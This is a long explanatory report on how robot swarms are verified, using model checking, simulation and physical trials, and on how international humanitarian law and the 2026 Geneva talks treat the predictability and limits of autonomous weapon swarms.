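Flying a whole swarm again after every update is slow and expensive, so developers also use simulation and formal proof. A physical trial shows what real machines did on one occasion. A simulation can cover thousands of runs, but only of simulated machines, and a formal proof can cover every possible run of a model that is usually simpler than the simulation. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone can't provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. One reason, given in the slides *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, is that these methods find errors only in the scenarios that somebody thought to construct.

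### Searching every state of a model

Model checking is an exhaustive computer search of a formal model for states that violate a requirement. An engineer writes down the states a robot can be in, the possible steps between them, and a requirement such as "no robot ever enters this zone". The program follows every possible step from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more. If it reaches a violation, it prints the sequence of steps to it, which the engineer can replay. Some versions also calculate how likely a violation is.

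Suppose a fault appears only when three particular messages all go missing, and each independently goes missing one time in a hundred. The fault would appear about once in a million missions, so 10,000 simulated missions would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A model checker would find the fault in a single search if the model allows messages to get lost.

The simplest way to model a swarm is to combine a separate model of each robot, but each added robot multiplies the number of combined states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, modelled robots moving on a grid of 25 squares. The model had 423 states with one robot and 177,243 with three, about 20 times as many for each robot added. Their program checked three robots in 15 seconds but ran out of time with seven.

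Early studies therefore covered tiny groups. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that considered only two or three robots. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that checks using a realistic probabilistic model of each robot had been feasible only for groups of fewer than four robots. Groups this small may not show the behaviour that matters, such as the movement towards a beacon, which required at least five robots.

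### Counting the robots in each state

If the robots are interchangeable, the model can record how many are in each state instead of which ones. Engineers call this a population model. For 100 robots with six possible states each, it has about 97 million combinations, far fewer than if each robot were modelled separately.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a model of this kind for robots that move carriers around a cloakroom. A robot can be searching for a carrier, picking it up or dropping it off, and each of these has its own collision-avoidance state. At every time step, a searching robot has to avoid something with probability P_a. Otherwise, it finds a carrier with probability P_s. If N robots are searching, then on average:

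- N × P_a start avoiding a collision
- N × (1 − P_a) × P_s start picking up a carrier
- N × (1 − P_a) × (1 − P_s) go on searching

With 100 searching robots, P_a = 0.2 and P_s = 0.1, on average 20 robots start avoiding something, 8 of the other 80 make the transition that has probability P_s, and 72 keep searching. Robots that have finished avoiding something then rejoin the search. The calculation takes no longer for 100,000 robots than for 100.

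The counts don't include the robots' positions, so they can't show whether two of those eight robots are blocking a door. An engineer can add positions to the list of states, but then the number of combinations grows again. A robot with broken motors is no longer interchangeable with the rest and needs its own states, and such a robot can hold back a whole group. The equations also give only averages. The number of robots still searching would usually be between 63 and 81, and an average doesn't describe rare events such as every robot stopping at once.

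Schupp and colleagues object that methods which scale well leave out the robots' physical dynamics, which may determine what the group does. In their example, a group of robots comes to flash lights in unison. Each robot has a clock, and when the clock reaches a set value, the robot flashes and resets it to zero. Whenever one robot flashes, the others multiply their clock readings by a fixed factor, and any clock that would reach the set value also resets to zero. If the set value is 10 seconds and the factor is 1.2, a robot at 9 seconds resets and is now in step with the one that flashed, while a robot at 5 seconds moves to 6. A count of waiting robots can't represent this because the outcome depends on the exact clock readings. Schupp and colleagues therefore give every robot its own model with a continuous clock, and the combined model again grows exponentially.

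In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt use both exhaustive and statistical model checking on a swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target. Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from a random sample of the model's runs, so it can handle larger models than exhaustive checking can, but it does not cover every run.

### Proofs for a swarm of any size

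An ordinary model check covers only one swarm size, but an armed force may launch eight drones one day and twelve the next. Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a method that can sometimes check every size at once. It models a few robots individually and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many robots each contains. The simplified model therefore stays the same size however large the swarm is.

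If the simplified model meets the requirement, so does every larger swarm. If it doesn't, the failure may be a false alarm, because the model allows some behaviour that no actual swarm could produce. The program then looks for a cutoff, which is a swarm size whose result, pass or fail, also holds for every larger swarm.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm, a published set of rules for keeping robots together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns round, and when it regains contact it turns left or right at random. They checked whether every robot would always eventually regain contact. Two robots met this requirement but three did not, so tests on a pair alone would have missed the problem. In the failing case, two robots go east and the third goes west. The third loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up.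 The cutoff was three, so the algorithm also fails for every larger swarm.

The method requires all the robots to behave identically and their surroundings to be finite. In this case they moved on a grid whose edges join up, so that a robot leaving on the east side comes back on the west. The model left out collision avoidance. Some swarms have no cutoff, and for those the search may never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their assumptions fit only a small fraction of possible swarms. The failure may also depend on the model's simplifications, because real robots never keep exactly the same speed and the third might eventually catch up.

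A later method checks whether a behaviour appears once a swarm is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that ten flying robots might hold a formation that breaks down when an eleventh joins. They show how to calculate a size from which a given requirement either always holds or always fails, so one check at that size settles the question for all larger swarms. Unlike the search for a cutoff, this calculation always finishes. For another set of rules for gathering robots together, again on 25 squares, the size was 16 and the requirement failed, so no swarm of 16 or more is certain to gather into one lasting cluster. The result does not cover smaller swarms, and checking 16 robots one by one can be a very large task.

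Both methods give yes-or-no answers, but a commander may want to know how likely a swarm is to succeed. Lomuscio and Pirovano extend the approach to probabilities in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. No procedure can answer every such question when the number of robots is unknown, so theirs works only in some cases.

### Five robots and a fire exit

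Abeywickrama and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bristol, combined formal models, simulations and physical trials of the same swarm. Five wheeled robots, each 25 cm across, had to find three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square and take them to a strip along one wall. The robots wandered at random and avoided obstacles. One corner of the arena, the red zone, represented the space in front of a fire exit, and a buffer 50 cm wide around it was the amber zone. The rules allowed no robots in the red zone and no more than one at a time in the amber zone.

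The researchers ran a simple simulation 1,000 times. It assumed that the robots recognised every object perfectly, and it removed each carrier after delivery. They ran a more detailed simulation ten times, which included friction, gravity and realistic noise and used the same control code as the physical robots. They then ran five trials with the physical robots. Each trial, simulated or real, lasted 200 seconds, so the physical evidence comes from less than 17 minutes of operation.

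They also built formal models from the simulation data by averaging the runs and sorting the resulting probabilities into five levels, then checked about 55 properties with a model checker called PRISM. PRISM searched the models exhaustively, but the models only summarized simulated runs, so they couldn't include a fault that never came up in the simulations. This check is therefore weaker than one on a model built directly from the robots' program.

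The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulations and in the physical trials. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of the 200 one-second steps, starting with step 11. The detailed simulation and the physical trials gave these averages:

| Seconds out of 200 | Detailed simulation (10 trials) | Physical robots (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
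| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

The agreement between these methods is strong evidence that the design breaks the rule. One genuine violation proves that it does, and methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to agree on one by mistake. But this violation was easy to find. The red zone covers about 11 per cent of the floor, and the robots apparently had no instruction to stay out of it, since the researchers suggest adding a beacon and redesigning the robots to avoid the area. The simulations might still miss a rare violation that remained after these changes.

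Five trials are too few to measure how far the simulation differs from reality. Abeywickrama and colleagues report averages but not how much the trials varied, and robots that move at random behave differently each time. If a robot had been stuck in the red zone for one whole trial and the other four had averaged 41 seconds, the overall average would still be 73 seconds. The researchers say that enough physical trials to measure the difference would cost too much. Even if all five trials had been free of violations, that result would have been compatible with a violation in up to 45 per cent of missions.

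The measurements also have gaps. The tracking cameras could lose a robot when it went under a carrier, and they recorded positions for only 79 to 90 per cent of the time. One robot went untracked for 22.8 seconds. The simulation figures are also slightly inconsistent. Any robot in the red zone also counted as being in the amber zone, so the amber zone should have been occupied for at least 46 seconds, but the two amber figures add up to only 42.

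The formal model showed that robots in the simple simulation were avoiding collisions more often than they were working, a problem that is easy to miss when watching individual robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, where machines keep reacting to one another and get nothing done, and propose random time limits on avoidance. The simulated swarm also broke a second rule, that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area. With five robots, a single stationary one is enough to break this rule, because it makes up 20 per cent of the swarm.

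### The reality gap

The difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour on physical machines is called the reality gap. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured it for 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions. People or algorithms had designed all the programs with the same simulator, and researchers had then run them on swarms of small wheeled robots. For each program, Ligot and Birattari compared the predicted performance with the real one:

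error = ((predicted − real) / real)²

The simulator used in the design had a median error of 1, which is the error when it predicts 20 deliveries and the robots make 10. Ligot and Birattari then tried a second version of the simulator, which they had tuned in earlier work to imitate the drops in performance seen on real robots. Its median error was 0.26, so a typical prediction was wrong by about half.

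Simulation was poor at predicting which of two programs would do better on physical robots. Across 43,520 pairs, the original simulator picked the better program 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the second version did so 54 per cent of the time. These figures may understate the simulators' accuracy, because most programs ran only once on physical robots, so the "better" of two similar programs may have done better by chance. When the two programs came from different kinds of design method, the second version was right 67 per cent of the time.

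The size of the error depended heavily on who or what had designed the program:

| How the program was designed | Median error, original simulator | Median error, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network evolved in simulation | Almost 26 | 1 |
| Automatically designed state machine or behaviour tree | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Human designer | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An error of 26 means that the predicted performance was about six times the real performance, while an error of 0.1 means that the prediction was off by about 30 per cent. Ligot and Birattari attribute the difference to overfitting, in which a design method produces programs that depend on details of one simulator and fail when conditions change.

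Researchers tested the alternative explanation, that the original simulator was inaccurate, by generating 80 new programs, 40 with each of two versions of the simulator, and running them on 20 physical robots. Evolved networks produced in the original simulator lost 81 per cent of their simulated performance, and those produced in the second version lost 86 per cent. For the automatically designed state machines, the losses were 29 and 25 per cent. Changing the simulator therefore made little difference to the loss. Designing a swarm in one simulator and testing it in another can still give a developer a useful warning, because a program that does much worse in the second will probably do worse in reality too.

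The review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* also gives reasons to doubt that more realistic simulators will close the gap. No simulation can be identical to the real system, and detailed simulations of thousands of robots would need an impractical amount of computing power. *Pogosim* (Cazenille, Macabre and Bredeche, 2025) describes a simulator that runs the same code as the physical robots. This prevents mistakes in rewriting the code for the robots, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about friction or sensors. The detailed cloakroom simulation also shared its code with the robots, and its results still differed from theirs.

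A crude simulation can be good enough if it includes whatever limits the real robots. In *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023), researchers used a simple simulation to choose settings at which nine robots should circle together, and the physical robots did so the first time all nine ran. The team's earlier robots, which had very poor sensors, couldn't do anything useful, and neither could simulated robots with equally poor sensors.

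Learned policies can also do far better than the evolved networks did. Geles and colleagues trained racing drones that did about as well in simulation as in three physical races, each between four identically trained drones. No one has yet compared how the formula that Clark and colleagues found for searching the seabed performs in simulation and in physical trials.

### Building a safety case with AERoS

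Developers with several kinds of imperfect evidence need a way to combine them. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a six-stage process adapted from guidance on machine learning. They point out that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not safety problems that arise from group behaviour.

In the first stage, developers describe the swarm, its surroundings, its hazards and the benefit they expect from using several robots. They then decide what the swarm as a whole must do to be safe. In the second stage, they turn this into measurable requirements for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. A swarm working in a cloakroom, for instance, should have fewer than one collision a day at speeds above half a metre per second. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of such collisions should rise by less than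 0.1 per cent.

In the third stage, which deals with data, developers decide which conditions the tests must include, such as sloping floors and communication faults, and how many repetitions to run. They also limit the information each robot can receive, for example to data from robots within five metres. The last three stages are modelling the emergent behaviour, verifying the model and deploying it. Developers can repeat stages as the design changes. Each stage produces a written argument, and the six arguments together make up the safety case.

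AERoS requires developers to state group requirements in numbers, which makes it obvious when the evidence falls short. Trials of 200 seconds provide very little evidence about collisions per day. Detecting a 0.1 per cent increase in an event that happens less than once a day would take thousands of years of operation, so developers would have to support that requirement by analysis or change it. None of the four groups of requirements (performance, adaptability, human safety and environment) covers an enemy. Abeywickrama and colleagues say the process suits any type of swarm, but an armed force would have to add requirements for jamming and decoys.

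### Safeguards during operation

Some faults will remain after this work, so developers can also install software monitors, like those in the coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, that check each vehicle's commands against a fixed safety rule during operation. The rule can be much simpler than the software that issues the commands, so engineers can examine it thoroughly even if that software is a neural network. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists a tool that generates such monitors from formal descriptions, with an autonomous rover as the example.

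Distance is a natural quantity to limit because a vehicle can measure it. A drone flying at speed v with braking deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which was about 4 metres for the aircraft in the coastal simulation. Two such drones flying straight at each other need about 8 metres between them, so a safeguard that treats the other drone as a fixed obstacle will act too late. A safeguard that always assumes the other drone is approaching at full speed will act in time but often stop the drone unnecessarily.

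A robot can enforce some of the AERoS requirements by itself. For example, robots must stay below 0.25 metres a second within three metres of a member of the public, and each robot can measure its own speed and its distance from people. Another requirement applies to the swarm as a whole, which must come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds. A robot cannot detect that it is about to make the tenth approach unless the others have reported theirs, and AERoS assumes that robots in real use have no access to data about the whole group.

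Designers can sometimes divide a group limit into individual ones. If each of three robots may approach people three times in 1,000 seconds, the group can't exceed nine approaches, even if the robots never exchange a message. But a robot that has used up its allowance must keep its distance, even if the other two have approached nobody. If a swarm of ten had the same group limit of nine, at least one robot would have no allowance. This method works only for upper limits. If every robot has missed a field, a safeguard that blocks commands can't make one of them go back and search it.

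The two fire-exit rules differ in the same way. A robot that detects a beacon can stay out of the red zone, but to follow the rule for the amber zone it also has to know whether another robot is there. Two robots arriving from different sides at the same moment might each find the zone empty and both enter. The robots could pass round a digital token and enter only while holding it, but a lost message might then keep them all out, and a faulty robot might enter without the token.

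Individual safeguards can cause a swarm to break a group rule. If every robot stops whenever another comes close, a crowded swarm may stop moving and exceed the limit on stationary robots. An outside observer with cameras could check the whole group at once, but it would have to keep every robot in view and reach each one by radio in time. In the Bristol trials, the cameras lost track of one robot for 22.8 seconds in a room less than four metres wide.

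## What commanders and the law need to foresee

Nobody can watch every member of a large swarm in flight, so a commander has to make most of her judgements before launch. The law of armed conflict requires her to foresee an attack's effects on people and property, but not to predict every movement. It also requires many states to examine how they expect to use a new weapon before they adopt it.

### Foresight before an attack and before adoption

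The main rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions include checking targets, choosing methods that spare civilians where feasible, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The Protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as these rules require.

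Proportionality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect, so an attack that kills a passer-by she couldn't have foreseen may still be lawful. But she needs some basis for her expectation. If she has no idea whether a swarm will strike in the fields or in the village, she can't weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually take "use" to mean normal use, so the reviewer needn't foresee every possible misuse. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

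Someone reviewing a swarm first has to decide what the weapon is. A single drone may have a clear normal use, such as hitting an armoured vehicle with a small warhead, but the swarm needs its own review for a stated operating envelope. Even a favourable review doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, since soldiers can commit crimes with weapons that have passed review, such as rifles.

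### A swarm approved for an area

Suppose a commander approves 16 drones, each with one warhead, to attack armoured vehicles in four square kilometres of farmland for 30 minutes. The drones divide the targets among themselves by auction and stop after eight strikes. Of the ten enemy vehicles in the area, nine are in open fields and one is against a farmhouse where four civilians are sheltering. For simplicity, assume that the drones hit eight different vehicles, that every combination of eight is equally likely, and that a strike on the vehicle by the farmhouse would kill all four civilians.

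The group forecast is that the swarm will destroy eight vehicles and kill an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 civilians, or 0.4 per vehicle. All the expected harm comes from one possible strike, which would kill four people and destroy one vehicle. A commander who looked only at the totals would miss this, and might consider the attack proportionate without seeing any need to change it. If she excludes the ground around the farmhouse, nine vehicles remain for eight strikes, so she loses almost nothing. The duty to take feasible precautions would normally require this exclusion.

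Some lawyers would reply that proportionality applies to the attack as a whole. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that the anticipated advantage means the advantage from the whole attack, not from isolated parts of it. On that view, the eight strikes could count as one attack, but the commander must still take precautions against avoidable harm. The Protocol also bans bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single target, so she couldn't approve a village as one large objective.

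Even after excluding the farmhouse, the commander can't predict which drone will hit which vehicle. There are about 4.7 billion ways to match eight of the 16 drones to eight of the nine vehicles. If the drones are identical and no civilians are near any of the nine vehicles, it doesn't matter legally which match occurs. She needs to know that every strike her limits allow would be lawful, which takes more than a forecast of the total but much less than a forecast of each drone's movements.

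This condition has to hold for the full 30 minutes because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the precise time of a strike, as Peys (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, a set of slides on military law. A family may drive up beside one of the nine vehicles after 20 minutes. The commander's original judgement would then be out of date, and an order to stop may not reach the drones if they are behind a hill.

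Checking each permitted strike separately isn't quite enough for a swarm either. Suppose one drone destroys a vehicle but its message about the strike gets lost. Ten minutes later, after villagers have come to help the wounded, a second drone hits the wreck. Either drone could lawfully have attacked the intact vehicle, but the second strike gains nothing and kills the villagers. The commander therefore also needs evidence about how the drones behave as a group, in this case how often they hit the same target twice.

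### The argument that nobody can verify a swarm

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more pessimistic. It lists obstacles to controlling a swarm, including the complexity of each machine, the lack of synchrony between operator and swarm, and the unpredictability of swarms without a central leader. It argues that "the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be validated and verified", so using one may violate international law. Verification checks that engineers have built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need.

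The argument needs two premises:

1. Nobody can verify and validate a swarm's collective behaviour.
2. A state may not lawfully use a weapon unless it has verified and validated that behaviour.

The first premise is too strong as a general claim. For example, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's methods can settle some yes-or-no questions about simplified swarms of any size. But the premise is close to true for a large armed swarm facing an enemy who jams its radios. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how rules for individual robots produce the group's behaviour. A reviewer therefore has no standard procedure for working out a swarm's behaviour from its rules, and has to rely on evidence about that particular swarm.

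The second premise is the weaker one. Article 36 requires a state to decide whether a weapon's use would be lawful, but it doesn't specify a method, and the rules on attacks concern their effects. An artillery crew can't predict exactly where a shell will land. If it knows that nearly all its shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point, it may fire at a position in open country but perhaps not at one beside a school. A commander could judge a swarm in the same way, given good evidence for the limits of what it can do. The comparison isn't perfect, because armies have measured the scatter of shells over many thousands of rounds, and an enemy might steer a swarm, but not a shell, by sending it false messages.

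The Lowy commentary says only that use "may" be a violation, and recommends that states carry out Article 36 reviews. That recommendation makes sense only if some swarms could pass. The argument is most convincing as a claim that the burden of proof falls on the state. A state that can't show how its swarm's effects stay within lawful limits shouldn't use the swarm, even if critics can't prove that the effects would exceed those limits.

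The ICRC similarly warns that the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons in general makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the ICRC contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Swarms add the problem of supervision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the summary of a 2016 UN meeting, according to which it was "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" over swarms of such weapons. They accept that interaction between machines may leave no human control in some circumstances, but deny that this is inevitable.

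### What limits exclude and what they leave

The main reply to the Lowy argument is that a commander can limit a swarm's actions without predicting them. In the farmland case, even if a fault in the shared software causes all 16 drones to err, they can make at most 16 strikes, because each has one warhead. If the limits on area and time also hold, all the strikes will fall within four square kilometres and half an hour.

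Governments have considered similar limits in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, recommends that states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The list doesn't include the number of machines, although in a swarm this affects how many strikes are possible and how the group behaves.

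Each limit leaves some harms possible:

| Limit | What it excludes if it works | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Strikes outside the boundary | A strike on a real target beside civilians inside the boundary |
| Time | Strikes after the deadline | Harm to people who arrive before the deadline |
| Target type | An attack on anything the software recognises as another type | A strike on a tractor that the software takes for an armoured vehicle, or on a crew that is surrendering |
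| Number of drones with one warhead each | More strikes than drones | Two strikes on one target, or every strike going wrong for the same reason |

An area limit works only if the drones calculate their position correctly. If false satellite signals make all 16 drones place themselves one kilometre too far west, they will stay inside the boundary on their own maps but search an area one kilometre east of the one the commander approved. The drones therefore need a second means of navigation.

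Some limits also depend on the drones' communication. The rule that the group stops after eight strikes works only if the drones keep an accurate shared count, and lost messages could lead to a ninth strike. If the commander instead sends only eight drones with one warhead each, she has no reserve, but the limit holds even if every radio fails.

Experts disagree about whether such limits make a weapon more predictable. In a statement to the Geneva talks, iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, calls them "boxed autonomy" and says that they can reduce harmful effects within the box but don't improve the predictability of the system itself. The ICRC says that limits do help, but it is referring to the predictability of the consequences of using the weapon, so both can be right. A drone in a small box may be as likely as before to mistake a tractor for a tank, but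 if there are no tractors in the box, that mistake can't hurt anyone. The rules on attacks concern consequences, so a well-chosen box can make an attack lawful, although an unreliable target detector would still be unsuitable for a town.

The ICRC (2026), in a working paper for the last session of the expert talks, recommends narrowing the possible targets further. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house can become a military objective when soldiers fire from it and stop being one when they leave, and a drone may not be able to detect the change. A tank usually remains a military objective, so the commander's judgement about it is less likely to go out of date during the mission. But its crew may surrender, and civilians may be nearby.

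### The US directive on autonomous weapons

American policy relies heavily on testing and approval. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Jim Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 edition, carried by ASDNews, says the Department requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before it approves any weapon. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The announcement adds that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

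The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or seek further input from an operator. Each drone in a swarm can check these two limits by itself, but not a shared limit on the number of strikes.

The policy doesn't rule out swarms. Breaking Defense quotes an official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but lays out requirements. According to another Breaking Defense report, the 2023 revision added a flowchart for approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

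The directive requires checking a changed weapon for new operating states. This check works well for software with clearly defined states, such as searching, attacking and returning, but it may miss changes in a learned policy. A retrained network can have the same three states and move between them in the same ways, yet choose different targets while attacking. Testers would therefore need to compare the network's decisions, as well as its states, before and after retraining.

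In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 edition of the directive as the most recent. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update it by 3 September and then review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The Department does not appear to have published a revised version by late November. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". An annual review would suit fast-changing technology, but it covers only the policy, so each new version of a weapon would still need its own checks.

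### The Geneva text of September 2026

The expert group in Geneva finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock the evening before. The agreed text required consensus among the states present. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is not binding but could open the way to treaty negotiations.

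The swarm in the farmland case would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under this text. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that a system counts if people set a class of targets and the system determines which ones to attack. He distinguished a class from a specific group that the attack's planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. "Armoured vehicles in this area" is a class, even if the commander has seen all ten vehicles in reconnaissance pictures.

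The treatment of predictability changed several times during the negotiations. The December 2025 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances, but it didn't contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". In January, participants in an online consultation pointed out that previously agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

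Negotiators put the terms back during 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said one revision corrected the text's failure to require that a weapon's effects, and not only its operation, be predictable. This correction was important for swarms because an engineer may be able to predict that drones will follow an auction rule correctly and still not know whether they will strike near the farmhouse. Another United Nations transcript shows that Australia found it hard to combine "predictable" and "explainable" in one provision because they have separate technical meanings.

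Delegations still disputed the terms on 3 September, the day before the deadline. In the morning session, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard the terminology in one paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law, but he had kept the paragraph because many others valued it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). In the afternoon, Peru supported the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile regretted that the draft no longer gave explainability the same status (United Nations, separate transcript of the afternoon session).

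Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and says that states including Russia and the United States weakened it. The text still bases its measures for reducing risk on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to in den Bosch's summary in the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

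The December draft recommended that states use testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. By 3 September, the draft required only that people "can understand" them. In den Bosch explained that day that actual understanding was difficult to ensure. A swarm could meet the weaker standard if its developers understood its effects, even if the commander who launched it did not.

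Existing law still binds commanders after the deletion. A commander whose state is party to the Protocol would be acting unlawfully if she launched an attack whose effects she couldn't limit as it requires. But the group lost a chance to agree on what developers and testers have to demonstrate before a weapon reaches her. Human Rights Watch also notes that the final text doesn't mention design and development. This is a serious gap for swarms, because their predictability depends largely on rules about messages, time-outs and group size, and developers choose many of these rules long before any attack.

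States also disputed the wording on human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed that term earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The American delegation argued that the term was new, wasn't a requirement of humanitarian law, and combined ideas that states interpret differently. The final text refers to "control and human judgment" instead. Human Rights Watch welcomes the text's affirmation that both are necessary to comply with international law, but Türkiye stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control at every phase. On that reading, a commander could control a swarm by setting its limits before launch.

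The December draft also recommended that a weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Türkiye's statement on the final text mentions mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, which suggests that some provision of this kind remained. For a swarm, such a provision should also cover changes that the drones make collectively, such as enlarging their search area by vote.

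Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the outcome fell well below its expectations. It still wanted to negotiate a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

### What the review conference agreed

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. It did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

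Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome of the talks and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would need to specify who must be able to predict which effects. Otherwise one state could forbid the farmland swarm because nobody can say which drone will hit which vehicle, and another could allow it because every strike the swarm is permitted to make would be lawful.

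The expert group can return to the wording on predictability before 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block it again.
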